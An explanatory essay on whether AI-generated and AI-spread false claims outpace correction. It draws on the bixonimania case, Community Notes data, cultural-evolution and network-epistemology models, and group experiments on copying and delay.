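# Does AI spread claims faster than society can correct them?

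## How to tell whether errors spread faster than they are corrected

Societies rely on error-correcting institutions, such as peer review, fact-checking and newspaper corrections desks, to find false claims and stop, label or withdraw them. This takes time because somebody has to look up a source, rerun a calculation or telephone a witness. Generative AI, software that produces text, images or video on request, has cut the cost of producing a plausible claim to a few cents or less, and social media and chatbots can spread that claim to many people within hours. Whether correction is now falling behind depends partly on the facts and partly on what we choose to measure.

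### An invented disease

Early in 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team made up an eye condition called bixonimania to see whether AI chatbots would repeat it. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, they published two blog posts and uploaded two papers to a preprint server, where scientists post studies before peer review. The name given for the papers' lead author translates as "lying loser", and at least one paper contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up". By April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as a rare condition, Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light, and ChatGPT was telling users whether their symptoms might fit.

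The claim then entered the medical literature. On 27 November 2024, three dermatologists, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes. In the discussion, they called bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition. The journal's editor-in-chief retracted the article on 30 March 2026, giving as the reason three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, *Retraction*, 2026). The dermatologists disagreed with the decision.

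The correction lag is the time from a claim's publication to its public correction. In this case it was sixteen months, or about two years counting from the preprints.

Gatekeeping, which means checking a claim before publication, could have stopped bixonimania earlier. The preprint server could have rejected the papers, the AI companies could have kept unreviewed preprints out of medical answers, and the journal's reviewers could have followed the reference. Correction means marking, amending or withdrawing a claim after publication. In this case, the server took the preprints down and the journal's editor issued a retraction. Gatekeeping delays every claim, true or false. Correction avoids this delay but helps only those who see it, and someone who read Copilot's answer in April 2024 probably never heard of the retraction.

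### Making, spreading and checking

In the bixonimania case, AI spread the claim. Arguments about AI and error often confuse this with two other changes, so "AI makes misinformation worse" may refer to the effort needed to make a claim, the speed at which it spreads, or the effort needed to check it. Each of these can change without the others.

*VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the cost of writing false or misleading news articles with the cost of checking them. Seven AI models wrote the articles at an average of 1.45 US cents each, and an AI agent with web search spent 17.86 cents checking one, 12.4 times as much. The ratio ranged from 3.6 to 169 depending on which model wrote the article, almost entirely because writing costs varied from 0.13 to 4.34 cents. Checking cost between 15 and 22 cents for every model's articles. The ratio will keep rising as models get cheaper,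 even if checking gets no harder, so it is weak evidence of whether checkers are keeping up. The checking cost is also small, equal to about twenty seconds of a person's time at $30 an hour.

How fast a claim spreads depends on how people repost it, how platforms rank posts and, since chatbots became common, what chatbots retrieve. It also depends on friction, meaning anything, accidental or deliberate, that makes a claim slower or harder to pass on. Being cheap to produce does not make a claim spread, and an article that costs its author a cent does almost no harm if nobody passes it on.

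A case from England shows that an expensive check can still be fast. After a small earthquake in Lancashire on 3 December 2025, an AI-generated picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster circulated on social media. According to Misbar's *Trains Halted After AI-Generated Image Falsely Shows U.K. Bridge Collapse* (2025), Network Rail, which runs Britain's rail infrastructure, learned of the picture at 00:30 and suspended all services over the bridge. Engineers inspected the bridge for about an hour and a half, and 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025) reports that 32 trains ran late. The transport minister Lord Hendy later told Parliament, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025), that Network Rail had treated the image like any other unconfirmed report. The picture presumably cost almost nothing to make and checking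 it took a night crew, but Network Rail had its answer before morning.

The cost of checking has also fallen for some tasks. *HALLMARK* (2026) reports that verifying one bibliographic reference costs a few cents with a language model and a fraction of a cent with simple rule-based software. A tool that only checks whether a reference exists would have accepted the bixonimania preprint, which did exist. On X, a Community Note is a short correction written by a contributor and displayed only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. X began letting AI programs write notes in September 2025. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run the system, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that the daily number of notes rated helpful has since grown by 86%.

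Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, doubts that such gains will be enough. Ma argues that the effort of producing a scientific paper used to work as a rough filter, and that AI has weakened this filter without making verification comparably easier. Better generators let one person produce many more papers, but even better verifiers still have to check them one at a time. This reasoning is persuasive for new research, where each argument needs its own reading, but weaker for rumours, which repeat. Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026), in *Community Notes Across Platforms*, matched claims that had received notes on X with posts on the rival network Bluesky, and 438 of the 916 matching posts appeared after a helpful note already existed. Those notes could have been reused on the Bluesky posts as soon as they appeared.

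Human judgement is still in short supply. Community Notes depends on volunteers to rate each note, and Miller and colleagues treat the volunteers' attention as the scarce resource. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) extends the point beyond Community Notes. It models a falling cost of automation against a cost of verification bounded by human time, and warns that using AI to verify AI produces false confidence because the systems share blind spots. Bixonimania is a small example. Chatbots from three companies were repeating it in April 2024, so none of them would have been much use then as a check on the others.

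### Four quantities

Whether correction keeps up depends on how quickly corrections appear relative to how fast false claims spread, what share of false claims are corrected at all, how many claims can be checked relative to how many come in, and how corrections affect the people who see them.

A lag means little on its own. A day's delay ruins the correction of a post that everyone sees within an hour, and hardly matters for a paper that people will cite for a decade. The natural yardstick is the half-life of a post, the time in which it collects half of all the reposts or views it will ever get. If attention decays smoothly, so that each further half-life brings half of what was left, then

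share of spread still to come = 2^(−lag / half-life)

Suppose a post's sharing has a half-life of 6 hours and a correction label arrives after 18. Three half-lives have passed, so 12.5% of the post's total sharing is still to come. A label that cuts later sharing by 46% then prevents about 6% of the total. If the same label arrives after 6 hours, half the sharing is still to come and the label prevents 23%. Even a perfect label would prevent only 12.5% at 18 hours, so a better label cannot make up for the longer delay.

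The 46% comes from Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*. They tracked 40,078 posts on X in the spring of 2023 and compared the 6,757 that received a note with weighted blends of similar posts that did not. Notes cut later reposts by 46.1% but total reposts by only 11.6%. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the share of reposting that was still to come when the average note appeared, about 25%. The same division, group by group, allows a rough test of the formula, here with a 6-hour half-life and the lag set at the middle of each of the first three ranges:

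| Note appeared after | Cut in later reposts | Cut in total reposts | Share still to come, from the data | Share still to come, from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% | 50% | 47% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% | 28% | 13% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% | 11% | 2% |
| Over 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% | about 2% | under 1% |

The formula works well for early notes but underestimates how much late ones help, because real posts keep spreading for longer than smooth decay predicts. Selection probably adds to the gap, since a post still circulating on its second day is more likely to attract the raters a note needs.

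Half-lives also vary widely between posts and between measures. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023) found a median half-life of about 80 minutes for views in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*. Of the forty election images in *Stop the [Image] Steal* (2022), nineteen reached half their shares within three hours, while one took 114.4 hours. A single half-life cannot adequately describe a claim that dies down and then returns in a second wave.

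The overall effect of corrections is proportional to coverage, the share of false claims that ever receive one. If the label that cuts sharing by 23% reaches one false post in five, and the posts are equally popular, it prevents under 5% of all false sharing. Checkers who pick the most popular falsehoods prevent more, so coverage weighted by views can be far higher than coverage by count. Both are hard to measure. Slaughter and colleagues could not estimate coverage for Community Notes because they would have needed access to every post on the platform and a reliable way to recognise the misleading ones.

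How effective a correction looks depends on the metric. The notes reduced later reposts by 46.1% but later views by only 13.5%, and neither figure measures whether people who saw both the post and the note stopped believing the post.

### What should count as being outpaced

Checking capacity is the number of claims an institution can check in a given time. Ma's condition for keeping up is that the resources needed to check one item, multiplied by the number of items, must not exceed what the community can collectively devote to checking. Most institutions have never fully met this condition, so the question is what happens as the number of items grows.

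Whether fact-checkers are keeping up depends on whether we measure the share of false claims they check or the number they leave unchecked. Suppose 100 false claims arrive each day and fact-checkers check 20 of them. If AI doubles both the number of false claims and the number checked, fact-checkers still check 20%, but the number left unchecked each day doubles from 80 to 160.

The right measure depends on how people encounter the claims. Someone scrolling through a feed reads about as many posts as before, however many exist. If true posts have doubled as well, that reader's chance of seeing an unchecked falsehood is the same, and coverage is the better guide. In a scientific literature, the 160 matter, because papers stay there, search engines and AI models draw on all of them, and a systematic reviewer has to deal with every relevant one. It seems fair to say that falsehood is outpacing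 correction in a feed when a growing share of what people see is false and uncorrected, and in a literature when false claims are added faster than anyone can correct them.

When checkers have too little capacity, their lag may stay short while the share of claims they check falls. If the checkers in the first example took every claim in order of arrival, they would be 800 claims behind after ten days, which is forty days' work, and the lag would keep growing without limit. In practice, checkers choose which claims to check. The main AI note writer on X takes the newest posts in its queue first, so when overloaded it would skip old posts and keep its lag short. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) forecasts both longer correction delays and a heavier checking load on institutions, but the heavier load could reduce coverage without lengthening delays.

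A larger volume of claims can also make a check less effective. In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka (2026) studied reviewers who can test only a few of the claims in a document. If a text makes ten claims, one of them false, a reviewer who tests five at random finds the error half the time. If the writer adds forty true claims, five tests find it only one time in ten. The longer document is more likely to pass, so passing is weaker evidence that it has no errors.

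### Did slowness ever filter out errors?

Much of the worry about speed rests on the hypothesis that slow spread removes errors, because people test claims, or the claims die out, before most of the public sees them. We can call this filtering by delay. Testing requires people who disagree. Fast communication may cut short what theorists call transient diversity, a period in which members of a group hold different views and so keep trying rival options. Claims die out through cultural selection, the process by which people copy and keep some socially learned ideas more than others. This removes errors only if people drop false ideas more readily than true ones, but they may keep a catchy false idea longer than a dull true one.

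The rival hypothesis is that friction slows truths and corrections as much as falsehoods. With a half-life of 6 hours and a lag of 18 hours, 12.5% of a claim's spread is still to come when the correction arrives. If friction doubles the half-life but leaves the lag unchanged, that share rises to 35%. If friction doubles the lag too, the share returns to 12.5%, and the only change is that everything happens later. Friction therefore helps when it slows the claim without slowing the checkers, or when it slows falsehoods more than truths. It is hard to slow falsehoods selectively using only the pattern of spread. Slaughter and colleagues note from earlier research that false stories travel farther than true ones, but that true and false stories of equal reach show the same patterns of reposting.

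Months passed between the bixonimania preprints and the journal article, but nobody involved in publishing the article read the source in that time.

Formal models can show the conditions under which delay filters out errors, but not how often those conditions hold. For that, experimenters can give groups the same task and vary only the delay, though only on a small scale and for an hour or two. Historical records cover centuries of slow spread, but errors nobody caught left little trace. Platform data measure lags and half-lives to the minute, mostly for claims that somebody noticed. Experiments on belief are needed to measure how a correction affects its reader. Retraction records date both the error and its withdrawal. Cases from peer review and newsrooms are too few and too selectively chosen to give rates, but they show which step of checking failed and who was responsible for it.

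## What models say about slow and fast spread

Theories from two fields are relevant to whether slow spread removes errors. Cultural evolution studies how ideas and skills change as people learn them from one another, often over generations. Network epistemology studies how people who share evidence come to agree, and whether what they agree on is correct. Most of this work is older than generative AI, but it isolates conditions that AI may be changing, such as how easily people can copy a claim and how many hear it at once.

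### Selection among ideas

Cultural evolution requires variation, selective copying and retention. People come up with different ideas, others copy some of these more than the rest, and the copied ideas last long enough for somebody to improve them. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) gives an example from West Greenland. Inuit hunters who took guns out in their kayaks found that the boat veered off course while they aimed. In 1824 a prominent hunter, Jens Reimer, fixed a wooden plate to his stern in imitation of a European ship's rudder. It was noisy and its fastenings tended to fail, but younger hunters copied it, perhaps because of his standing. Embarrassed by their crude versions, they hid them below the waterline, and soon discovered that a hidden plate let them shoot from the boat. Small improvements over fifty years produced the modern kayak keel.

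The young hunters may have shown prestige bias, a tendency to copy successful or admired people whether or not what they do is any good. Content bias is a tendency to adopt an idea because of something in the idea itself, such as being easy to remember or frightening. Conformist bias is an exaggerated tendency to follow the majority. If you are a conformist and 60% of the people around you hold a view, your chance of adopting it is higher than 60%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) describes a model in which conformity makes up for bad copying. Individuals often misunderstand what they learn, but they lean towards the most common version, so that version stays common in the next generation, whether it is correct or mistaken.

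Some theorists doubt that people copy ideas. The anthropologist Dan Sperber argues that people usually reconstruct an idea from partial information, and that shared habits of thought make their versions converge. If he is right, correcting every existing copy of an error may not be enough, because people will keep coming up with it again.

Selective copying lets a population know more than any of its members. In the 1840s, Sir John Franklin's expedition starved on King William Island because his men did not know how to live there and could not work it out in two years. The Netsilik Inuit had lived there for almost a thousand years. Often nobody knows why a practice works, but selective copying can preserve it anyway. Boyd and colleagues describe food taboos in Fiji that stop pregnant women from eating the sea creatures most likely to poison them. The women share the taboos but explain them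 in quite different ways, so many of the explanations are presumably wrong.

People who rely on knowledge they cannot check will also pick up common mistakes that are not obviously false or harmful. Boyd and colleagues treat this as a drawback that comes with being able to learn so much from others.

### Rogers's paradox

Boyd and colleagues explain why copying can fail to make a population better off, even though it spares most people the effort of discovery. Copiers do no testing. While they are rare, most of them learn from somebody who has tested. As they multiply, they increasingly copy other copiers, and if conditions change in the meantime, the last to copy end up with outdated knowledge. Copying keeps spreading until copiers do no better than testers, and by then the population does no better than one in which everybody tests. This result is called Rogers's paradox, after the anthropologist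 Alan Rogers, who described it in 1988.

Suppose correct knowledge is worth 10 to whoever has it, and testing always finds it but takes effort worth 2, so a tester ends up with 8. If copying takes effort worth 1, people will switch to copying until copied knowledge is right only 90% of the time, because 10 × 0.9 − 1 is also 8. If copying becomes effortless, more people will switch, until copied knowledge is right only 80% of the time. Easier copying makes copied knowledge less accurate, and everyone still ends up with 8.

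Accuracy in this example depends on how much more effort testing takes than copying. If AI reduced the effort of testing by more than it reduced the effort of copying, copied knowledge would become more accurate. But the example also assumes that copiers suffer for their mistakes, which eventually stops copying from spreading. Someone who reposts a false story about a distant event usually loses nothing, so copying can then spread much further.

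The paradox disappears when people copy selectively. In other models that Boyd and colleagues discuss, people test for themselves when testing is easy and reliable and copy when it is not, and the population does better than it would without copying. The population also benefits when people improve what they have copied before passing it on, or compare several teachers and learn from the most successful.

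### Forgetting as a filter

In *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, Lewis and Laland (2012) simulated a population that starts with two simple ideas. At each of 5,000 steps, it invents an idea, combines two, modifies one or loses one. Complex culture developed only when losses made up half the steps or fewer, and far more of it developed at 40% than at 50%. This is partly because every step adds or removes one idea, so a population that loses more than it gains ends up with none. However, loss was still the most important factor when the researchers let all four rates vary independently. They conclude that accurate copying is the key to cumulative culture because it makes ideas last longer.

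In the simulation, less useful ideas were more likely to disappear, so each loss tended to improve what remained. When losses were rare and modifications frequent, poor variants piled up alongside good ones, which Lewis and Laland attribute to the lack of loss. *Cumulative Culture*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, makes the related point that accurate copying has to go together with a preference for keeping beneficial changes. Digital storage makes losses rarer, because a search engine or chatbot can find an old rumour that nobody remembers.

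### Slow and fast selection

*The Cultural Evolution of Cultural Evolution* (Birch and Heyes, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of cultural selection. In the slow kind, children learn a skill from their parents, and the skill spreads because people who have it raise more children. Something like this seems to be happening among bottlenose dolphins in Shark Bay, Australia. Some wear sponges on their beaks to probe the sea floor for food. Daughters learn this from their mothers, and mothers who do it appear to have more offspring. In the fast kind, people compete for learners. A technique spreads because others choose to copy it, and it can spread through a population within one generation.

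Slow selection favours whatever helps people survive threats such as hunger and disease, which need not be a true belief. Fast selection favours whatever attracts learners. That may still be a good guide to quality when learners can see the result for themselves, as with a bow that shoots farther, but it is a poor guide when they cannot, as with most medical claims. The claims people copy are true only to the extent that people can recognise truth and prefer it.

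Speed matters because a small advantage in retelling compounds. Suppose each person who hears a dull truth tells one other person on average, while each person who hears a catchy falsehood tells 1.2. If both start with the same audience, after ten rounds of retelling the falsehood reaches about six new people for every one the truth reaches. Suppose also that each day checkers stop a fifth of the people who would have passed the falsehood on. With one round of retelling a day, its audience changes by a factor of 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so it slowly dies out. With four rounds a day and everything else unchanged, the daily factor is 1.2⁴ × 0.8, or about 1.66, so the audience grows by about two thirds every day.

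### Zollman's researchers

In the models so far, the people who check a claim are separate from those who spread it. In scientific research, the same people often do both, and what they hear from colleagues affects what they test. In 2007 the philosopher Kevin Zollman applied a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal to this case (Zollman, *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*).

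A group of researchers must choose between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that may be better or worse. Each researcher starts with some belief about the new treatment and, in every round, uses whichever treatment she thinks is better. She then sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is linked to, and updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The process ends when everyone is almost certain that the new treatment is better, or when everyone has abandoned it. In the second case, no one tries it again, because using the old treatment produces no evidence about the new one.

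Zollman compared a ring, in which each researcher hears from two neighbours, with a complete network, in which everyone hears from everyone. He made the new treatment slightly better and ran each simulation 10,000 times. Researchers in the ring settled on the right answer more often, but took longer. He then tried every possible network of up to six researchers and found the same trade-off. Four of the five most reliable six-person networks had so few links that removing any link would have split the group in two, while the fastest networks were complete or nearly complete.

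A small example shows why. Ten researchers each try the new treatment on ten patients. It works 51% of the time, against 50% for the old one. Each researcher starts with what statisticians call a Beta(6,5) prior, which amounts to having already seen six successes and five failures. After s successes in n further trials, her estimate of the success rate is

(6 + s) / (11 + n)

The estimate starts at 6/11, or about 55%, and she gives up if it falls below 50%.

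In the complete network, everyone sees all 100 trials. With 50 successes, the estimate is 56/111, just above 50%, and all ten carry on. With 49, it is 55/111, just below 50%, and all ten give up. A treatment that works 51% of the time has a 38% chance of producing 49 or fewer successes in 100 trials.

In the ring, each researcher sees 30 trials and gives up after 14 or fewer successes. The chance of this is also about 38%, so each researcher is about as likely to be misled as when she hears from more colleagues. Hearing from fewer still protects the group, because different members see different data. The second, fifth and eighth researchers have no trials in common, so the chance that bad luck misleads all three is 0.385³, or 5.7%, and the chance that it misleads all ten cannot be higher. Anyone who keeps testing also sends new results to her neighbours, who may change their minds again.

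| What each researcher sees before deciding | Number of trials | Chance that one researcher gives up | Chance that all ten give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only her own results | 10 | 35% | 0.003% |
| Her own and two neighbours' results | 30 | 38.5% | At most 5.7% |
| Everyone's results | 100 | 38.2% | 38.2% |
| Everyone's results, after ten rounds of testing | 1,000 | 25% | 25% |

The last row shows the effect of delay without isolation. The ring limits who hears what, however quickly messages travel. In the last row, everyone hears everything, but only after all ten have tested the treatment for ten rounds. The chance of a collective mistake falls from 38% to 25%, entirely because of the extra trials. A delay during which nobody tests anything, as with bixonimania, does not help.

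The table covers only the first decision, and giving everyone the same initial belief makes the complete network more fragile. A group with mixed beliefs can still reach the wrong conclusion. Zollman describes four researchers who put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. The two optimists test it, and there is a 16% chance that both get discouraging results. If that happens and all four researchers see both results, everyone stops testing the treatment. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, she would have put the chance at about 56% and kept testing.

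### How often sparse networks help

Zollman's result depends on the problem being hard. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran his model with many other settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). Zollman had set the better treatment's success rate at 50.1%. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage fell to less than two percentage points at a success rate of 51% and vanished at 52.5%. It was also smaller when researchers collected more data per round or when the group was larger. Likewise, in the worked example, if the new treatment succeeded 60% of the time, the chance of 49 or fewer successes in 100 trials would be under 2%.

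A ring can take much longer than a complete network to reach the truth. With 100 researchers and a success rate of 50.1%, researchers in the ring always found the truth, but took 1,977 rounds on average. Those in the complete network found it 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average. If a round lasted a month, the ring would take about 165 years, for a gain in reliability of less than one percentage point. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* also warns that the mechanisms that keep scientists' practices diverse can do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory.

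Rosenstock and colleagues find it odd to withhold data from researchers when good data are scarce. They would rather raise the standard of evidence for accepting or rejecting a theory, or have some researchers persist with an unpopular option. Either approach would keep testing going while letting everyone see all the results. A related model they re-examined supports this, since the complete network did better than the ring when agents often tried the option they thought worse.

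Most viral falsehoods are easy problems in this sense. One inspection showed that the railway bridge in Lancaster had not collapsed, and opening the bixonimania preprint would have shown that the disease was not real. Zollman's model gives little reason to slow the sharing of evidence about such claims. It is more relevant to questions on which single studies are often misleading, such as whether a drug has a small benefit.

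Zollman's researchers have two options, but many problems have thousands of possible solutions. David Lazer and Allan Friedman modelled such problems in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007). Their agents copied a neighbour who had a better solution (exploitation) and otherwise tinkered with their own (exploration). Agents in networks that spread information efficiently did better in the short run but worse in the long run, because they soon all adopted the same good solution and stopped looking for a better one.

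This also depends on how difficult the problem is. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a review of the field, Zollman (2025) compares the possible solutions to a landscape in which height represents quality. If there is only one hill, anyone who keeps walking uphill will reach the top, so diversity adds little. If there are many hills, a group that rushes to the first high one may never find the highest. In this model, efficient communication spreads a solution that is better than what people had before. The harm is that they stop searching too soon, which is a different problem from the spread of false claims.

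### When somebody wants the debate to continue

The researchers in Zollman's model are all honest. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) adds a propagandist, modelled on the tobacco industry's campaign to cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. It also adds policy makers, who do no research of their own, start out sceptical of the better theory and update their beliefs on whatever evidence reaches them. The propagandist sees every scientist's results and forwards to the policy makers, unaltered, only those that happen to favour the worse theory. The scientists often converge on the better theory while the policy makers become almost certain that the worse one is right.

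On average, each round multiplies a policy maker's confidence in the truth by two factors, one that raises it (evidence directly from scientists) and one that lowers it (the propagandist's selection of evidence). A longer debate brings policy makers closer to the truth if the product of these factors is above one. If the product is below one, each further round moves them away from the truth, so they do best when the scientists agree quickly.

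In a model by Weatherall and colleagues, slower spread among scientists helped policy makers in one case and hurt them in another. When the better option worked 70% of the time and each experiment had 20 trials, policy makers did better if the scientists formed a ring, where results spread slowly, than if they formed a complete network, where results spread fast. When the better option worked 55% of the time and each experiment had 5 trials, policy makers did better with the complete network. The difference lies in how many experiments the propagandist can use to mislead policy makers. Fewer than 2% of experiments produce more failures than successes in the first case, and about 41% do in the second. Rosenstock and colleagues found that the ring helps scientists most on hard problems with small experiments, as in the second case, so the same delay can make scientists more reliable and policy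 makers less reliable.

More research does not necessarily help policy makers. If each one listens to a fixed number of scientists, adding more scientists gives a propagandist more misleading results to choose from, while the policy makers hear no more from the scientists themselves. As a result, policy makers often end up with worse beliefs. A propagandist who pays for research can also mislead them without fraud. The best strategy is to split the budget into the smallest possible studies, which are more likely to give misleading results, and publish only the studies that do.

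Journalists can have a similar effect without meaning to. In another version of the model, policy makers learn about the research only from a journalist who reports one result for each side in every round. This slows their acceptance of the better theory, because the equal coverage hides how strongly the evidence favors it.

### Herding, and why corrections travel less far

People often see others' conclusions but not their evidence. Zollman's review illustrates the danger with a bag of red and blue marbles. Each person in a line privately draws three marbles and then announces which colour she thinks is more common. Suppose you are fourth and draw two blue and one red, but the three people before you all said red. The first must have drawn at least two reds, which cancels out your draw. The second probably had some reason to agree, so you say red too. Everyone after you reasons the same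 way, so their announcements add nothing to what the first few people saw. Economists call this herding. It can lead a whole group to the wrong answer even when everyone reasons correctly and their combined draws point to the right one.

The review also describes a model by LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor in which anyone may pick up a new claim, but only people who have already picked it up take an interest in its correction and pass it on. The correction therefore has a smaller audience than the claim, even if it comes promptly and is just as easy to understand.

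The same review points out that no network is best for every message. A network that spreads a useful discovery quickly will spread a false claim just as quickly, so nobody can design the ideal network without knowing which it will carry.

### Where AI fits into the models

In Rogers's terms, a chatbot that answers from existing text without testing it is a copier. When people publish its answers and later chatbots are trained on them, more steps separate a claim from the original observation. An AI system that runs an experiment or looks up an original record is a tester, and more testers would improve the information that everyone else copies.

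*The dynamics of cultural systems* (Jansson, 2026) describes how AI selects among ideas. People filter new ideas by how well they fit what they have already learned. Language models learn the associations in human writing, and Jansson argues that these models and recommendation algorithms now filter and recombine information automatically, reshaping the culture that produced them. Selection by fit favours a plausible falsehood over a surprising truth. Bixonimania, for example, fitted familiar worries about screens and blue light.

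AI also changes the structure of the network. Zollman's review covers models in which people repeatedly average their opinions with those of their contacts. In these models, the best-connected people have the most influence, and the group is most accurate when those people are also the most reliable. A chatbot that millions of people consult is better connected than any person. If it is more reliable than the sources people would otherwise use, it should make their beliefs more accurate on average. But its mistakes will reach most of them at once, leaving fewer people with a different view who might notice the errors.

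### Four ways delay could filter out errors

Based on the models, delay could remove errors in four ways: people have time to test claims, they judge claims independently, false claims fail locally before they spread further, and gatekeepers filter them out. Near-instant spread affects some of these more than others.

Delay gives people time to test a claim before most others act on it. This explains the improvement from 38% to 25% in the worked example, which happens only if somebody uses that time. Near-instant spread removes the time unless checking speeds up too. Faster checking could restore it for claims that someone can settle by looking at a record, but a clinical trial still can't finish until its patients' outcomes are known.

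Slow communication also used to keep people's judgements independent, because they made up their minds before they knew what others thought. Near-instant spread removes this protection when a post arrives with everyone's reactions to it. A platform could deliver posts instantly and still keep judgements independent by hiding the reactions until the reader has formed an opinion. Because independence depends on what people see before they judge, it would be lost if everyone put the question to the same chatbot, however long they took.

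A bad idea may also fail in one place before it reaches the next. A village that adopts a useless crop goes hungry, and its neighbours notice. Near-instant spread damages this mechanism more than the other three, because everyone can adopt an idea before its first users find out how it turned out. Societies can recreate the mechanism deliberately by trying a drug or a policy on a few people first. But local failure never helped much against claims that nobody acts on, such as a false story about a distant king, which could circulate for centuries without harming its believers.

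Gatekeepers check claims before publication, so their scrutiny does not depend on how fast claims spread afterward. A journal can spend six months reviewing a paper and then release it worldwide in a second. Gatekeeping can therefore still work when claims spread almost instantly, if gatekeepers have the capacity to check what they receive and readers still get their claims through them. Preprint servers, social media and chatbots let claims reach readers without going through a gatekeeper.

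## Laboratory experiments on groups, copying chains and delay

Models of slow and fast spread rest on assumptions about how people copy, and experiments can test some of these. Researchers can vary how soon group members hear from one another, pass a message down a line of people, or make people stop and think before sharing something.

### Groups that share at once and groups that share later

In Derex and Boyd's *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016), 144 students in Montpellier played a computer game in groups of six, trying to develop a remedy for a virtual virus. In each of 72 trials, a student had 25 seconds to combine three ingredients from a stock that began at six. Every mixture earned a score, and the best mixtures unlocked new ingredients. A group could progress along two separate lines, but after the third discovery on either line it could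 go further only by combining the two.

In twelve groups, all six students saw one another's mixtures and scores after every trial. In the other twelve, students worked in pairs and saw only their partner's results for the first 36 trials. After that, one student at a time visited another pair for three trials and then returned to their own. Seven of these partly connected groups made the third discovery on both lines, and all seven then combined them. None of the fully connected groups made both discoveries. Each condition had only twelve groups, but chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in 200 experiments.

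The fully connected groups were ahead at first. When somebody found a useful ingredient, the others adopted it within two trials almost 70% of the time. Soon the whole group was developing the same line of remedies, and starting on the other line would have lowered their scores. On average, these groups made their best remedy by trial 35, about halfway through the game.

A period of isolation did not always help. In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all the pairs had happened to follow the same line, so visitors had nothing new to offer. In the other two, the pairs started on different lines, but after the visits the less successful pairs gave up theirs and copied the leaders. Derex and Boyd note that learning a new ingredient in the game took no effort. Outside the laboratory, small isolated groups often lose skills, so the researchers expect some intermediate level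 of contact to work best.

Two earlier studies gave mixed results. In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (Mason, Jones and Goldstone, 2008), people guessed numbers for points and saw their neighbours' guesses and scores. Networks made up of local cliques did better on problems that needed a broad search, while networks with more long-range links did better on problems that needed less searching. *Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012) reports 256 online experiments with groups of 16. The experiments used a problem that theorists expected to favour networks that spread information slowly, but networks that spread it quickly did better.

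Derex and Boyd attribute the conflict to the task. Mason and Watts's players searched a map for the most rewarding spot and could move from any point to any other, so a group stuck on a mediocre hill could reach a better one in a single lucky move. In the remedy game, a student who switched to the neglected line had to work through several poor mixtures before reaching a good one. In a later experiment with data scientists, *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, participants could likewise improve their own solution only in small steps, although they could copy anybody else's outright. The slower networks found better solutions.

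The way people copy also matters. Barkoczi and Galesic simulated ten networks in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* and could reproduce either result by changing the copying rule. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *What Makes Groups Successful?*, well-connected groups did better when members followed the majority, and sparser groups did better when members copied the best solution. This makes sense if following the majority delays copying, since several people must adopt a new solution before the rest do, and the rest keep working on their own in the meantime. In a related model, from *Copy or collaborate?*, fully connected groups did well when members worked together first and copied later.

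In all these games, players received a prompt and accurate score for whatever they tried, so nobody could go on believing that a bad remedy was a good one. Someone who reads a medical rumour gets no such score. The experiments therefore show that fast sharing can end a search too early, which supports Lazer and Friedman's model, but they provide little evidence about whether it spreads falsehoods. A half-hour game with five strangers also leaves out reputations, editors and people paid to mislead. The great strength of these experiments is that they choose at random who works in isolation, so the difference in results must come from the isolation and not from the kind of people who prefer it.

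*Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments* studies something closer to the spread of false claims. Players could send their neighbours "safe" or "danger" signals, and an informant in the network could send an accurate warning if a disaster was coming. Safe signals spread faster than danger signals whether or not they were true, so false reassurances spread faster than true warnings. In a related experiment with repeated rounds, *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, false safe signals spread further than true warnings in the first round, but the warnings spread further in later rounds, presumably because players had learned that false reassurances could harm them.

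### What retelling does to a message

News that spread slowly by word of mouth was also retold many times. Psychologists study retelling with transmission chains, in which the first person reads something and reproduces it from memory, the second does the same with the first person's version, and so on. *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008) traces the method to the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who published his studies in 1932. Bartlett's stories became much shorter, lost most of their detail and came to resemble what the tellers already knew. English participants who retold Native American folk tales left out the supernatural events that made no sense to them, or put familiar events in their place.

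Later copying-chain experiments showed that some kinds of material last better than others, for reasons that have little to do with truth. Mesoudi and Whiten report that people pass on information about social relationships more faithfully than other information, and that stories drift towards gender stereotypes. Ideas that break one or two common-sense expectations, such as a ghost that walks through walls, last better than ordinary or thoroughly bizarre ones.

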